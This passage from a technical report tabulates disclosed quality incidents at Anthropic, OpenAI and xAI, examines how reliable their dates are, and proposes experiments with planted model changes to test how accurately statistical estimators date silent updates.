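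**Anthropic, March and April 2026.** The three changes behind the complaints about Claude Code all ended within seven weeks of the start of the first. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, fixed the caching bug on 10 April and removed the system-prompt instruction on 20 April. The starts and ends make six change points. The closest two are three days apart, slightly less than the three and a half days that the theory suggested for changes like the one in the running example.

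Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an auditor sending single questions would never have triggered it. Several weeks of internal tests found no problem with the system-prompt instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably with separate samples would take nearly 3,000 answers from before the change and nearly 3,000 from after.

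| Incident | Began | Company began to respond | Ended | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Late August | 4 September | 0.8% of requests, later up to 16% |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | 28–29 April | All GPT-4o users in ChatGPT after the rollout |
| Grok on X, prompt change | 14 May 2025 | Within hours | Same day | Not disclosed |
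| Grok on X, outdated instructions | 7 July 2025 | Next day | Next day | Not disclosed |
| Claude Code, lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Early March | 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| Claude Code, caching bug | 26 March 2026 | Not disclosed | 10 April | Sessions idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code, system prompt | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | Not disclosed |

### How reliable are the disclosed dates?

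Even a company's own dates can be uncertain by a day or more. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, dates one fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 to between 26 August and 5 September. The later postmortem dates the release of the faulty code to 25 August and its withdrawal from Haiku 3.5 to 4 September. Anthropic fixed a separate fault, which misrouted requests, on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September.

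Disclosures that give the hour also need careful reading. xAI's "3:15 AM PST" could mean 10:15 or 11:15 UTC, because California is on daylight time in May. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), which copies a notice from Anthropic, lists an incident as lasting "about 9 hours". The notice describes a fault in Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, which is 56.5 hours. The shorter figure presumably measures how long the incident page stayed open. An auditor who used it as ground truth would conclude that an accurate estimate was wrong.

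Disclosed incidents are also an unusual sample. Companies mostly explained these changes because users had noticed and complained, so we can learn little from them about updates that nobody noticed, which are the ones for which an auditor most needs statistics.

The log-probability study also covered none of these incidents. Anthropic was not among its ten providers, the GPT-4o update was in ChatGPT, and the Grok changes affected the bot on X. Several of the incidents happened in a product built on a model, so an auditor who sent prompts only to the API might have recorded no change. Anthropic confirmed that the 2026 changes did not affect its API.

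Public change logs could supply more dates. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports that xAI promised after the May incident to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. A history of those files would show when the published prompt changed, but it might not show a fault like the one in July, when separate code inserted old instructions.

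### An experiment with planted changes

None of these monitoring studies uses inspect, U-PRA or any other sparse high-dimensional estimator. The log-probability study averages the shifts of all the tokens, B3IT averages the distances for its five prompts, and Leshin and colleagues add up the distances for all their prompts. None of the studies reports a margin of error for a date. To find out how well a sparse estimator dates silent changes, researchers would have to plant changes of known date and size.

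Researchers could start with data like those from TinyChange, for which Chauvin and colleagues collected 10,000 responses to each prompt from every original and altered model. They can make an artificial record by drawing readings from the original model up to a random date and from an altered one after it. With 16 prompts and 20 log-probabilities for each, a reading has 320 coordinates. Comparing all the responses from the two models would give a good estimate of the jump vector and show how many coordinates each kind of update moves.

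The researcher can then run inspect, U-PRA, the plain sum of squares and the peak of the 24-reading comparison on the same records. In theory, if the noise is independent and the jump direction is known, errors for small jumps should have a standard deviation of about $5.1\,\sigma^2/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, calculated for each record. The ratio of the actual errors to this figure would show how much accuracy an estimator loses by having to find the direction.

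Such artificial records would make every method look too good, because independent draws leave out server conditions that persist across readings. A more realistic version would run the old and new models side by side for 90 days, on similar hardware and under the same simulated customer traffic. The researcher could then switch from one series to the other at any hour and keep the correlation within each. One pair of models would provide about 2,000 possible change dates, but those records would share most of their readings, so the experiment would still need many pairs.

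With more independent records, the experiment can check the margins of error more precisely. If 95% intervals contain the true date 95% of the time, about 475 records would measure that percentage to within two points. Some records should contain no change, so that the researcher can count false alarms. Others should contain only a server restart, because installing a new model usually involves one and the restart might shift the readings. The people estimating the dates should not know which records are which, and they should fix every threshold in advance.

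The final stage would use a commercial service. In September 2026, Together AI (2026) introduced a tool that moves live traffic from one model to another behind the same address, gradually or all at once. It works on endpoints that customers rent, and the company's software logs the traffic shifts. A researcher could therefore make a sudden switch, a 10% rollout, or an update withdrawn after two days, and know when each happened. The researcher would have to generate background traffic, since a rented endpoint has no other customers.

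Leshin and colleagues ran a small version of this on their own model, but they measured only the delay before each alarm. An experiment on dating would keep the readings from both sides of the change and measure how far the estimated date was from the true one. It would also need much smaller changes than most of those they tested.

Researchers could supplement the planted changes with announced redirects on shared endpoints, which carry real traffic from other customers. Together AI gives three days' notice, which would leave time to increase the query rate before the switch. Its change log gives only the day of each entry, so comparing an estimated date with the log could reveal an error of several days but not one of a few hours.
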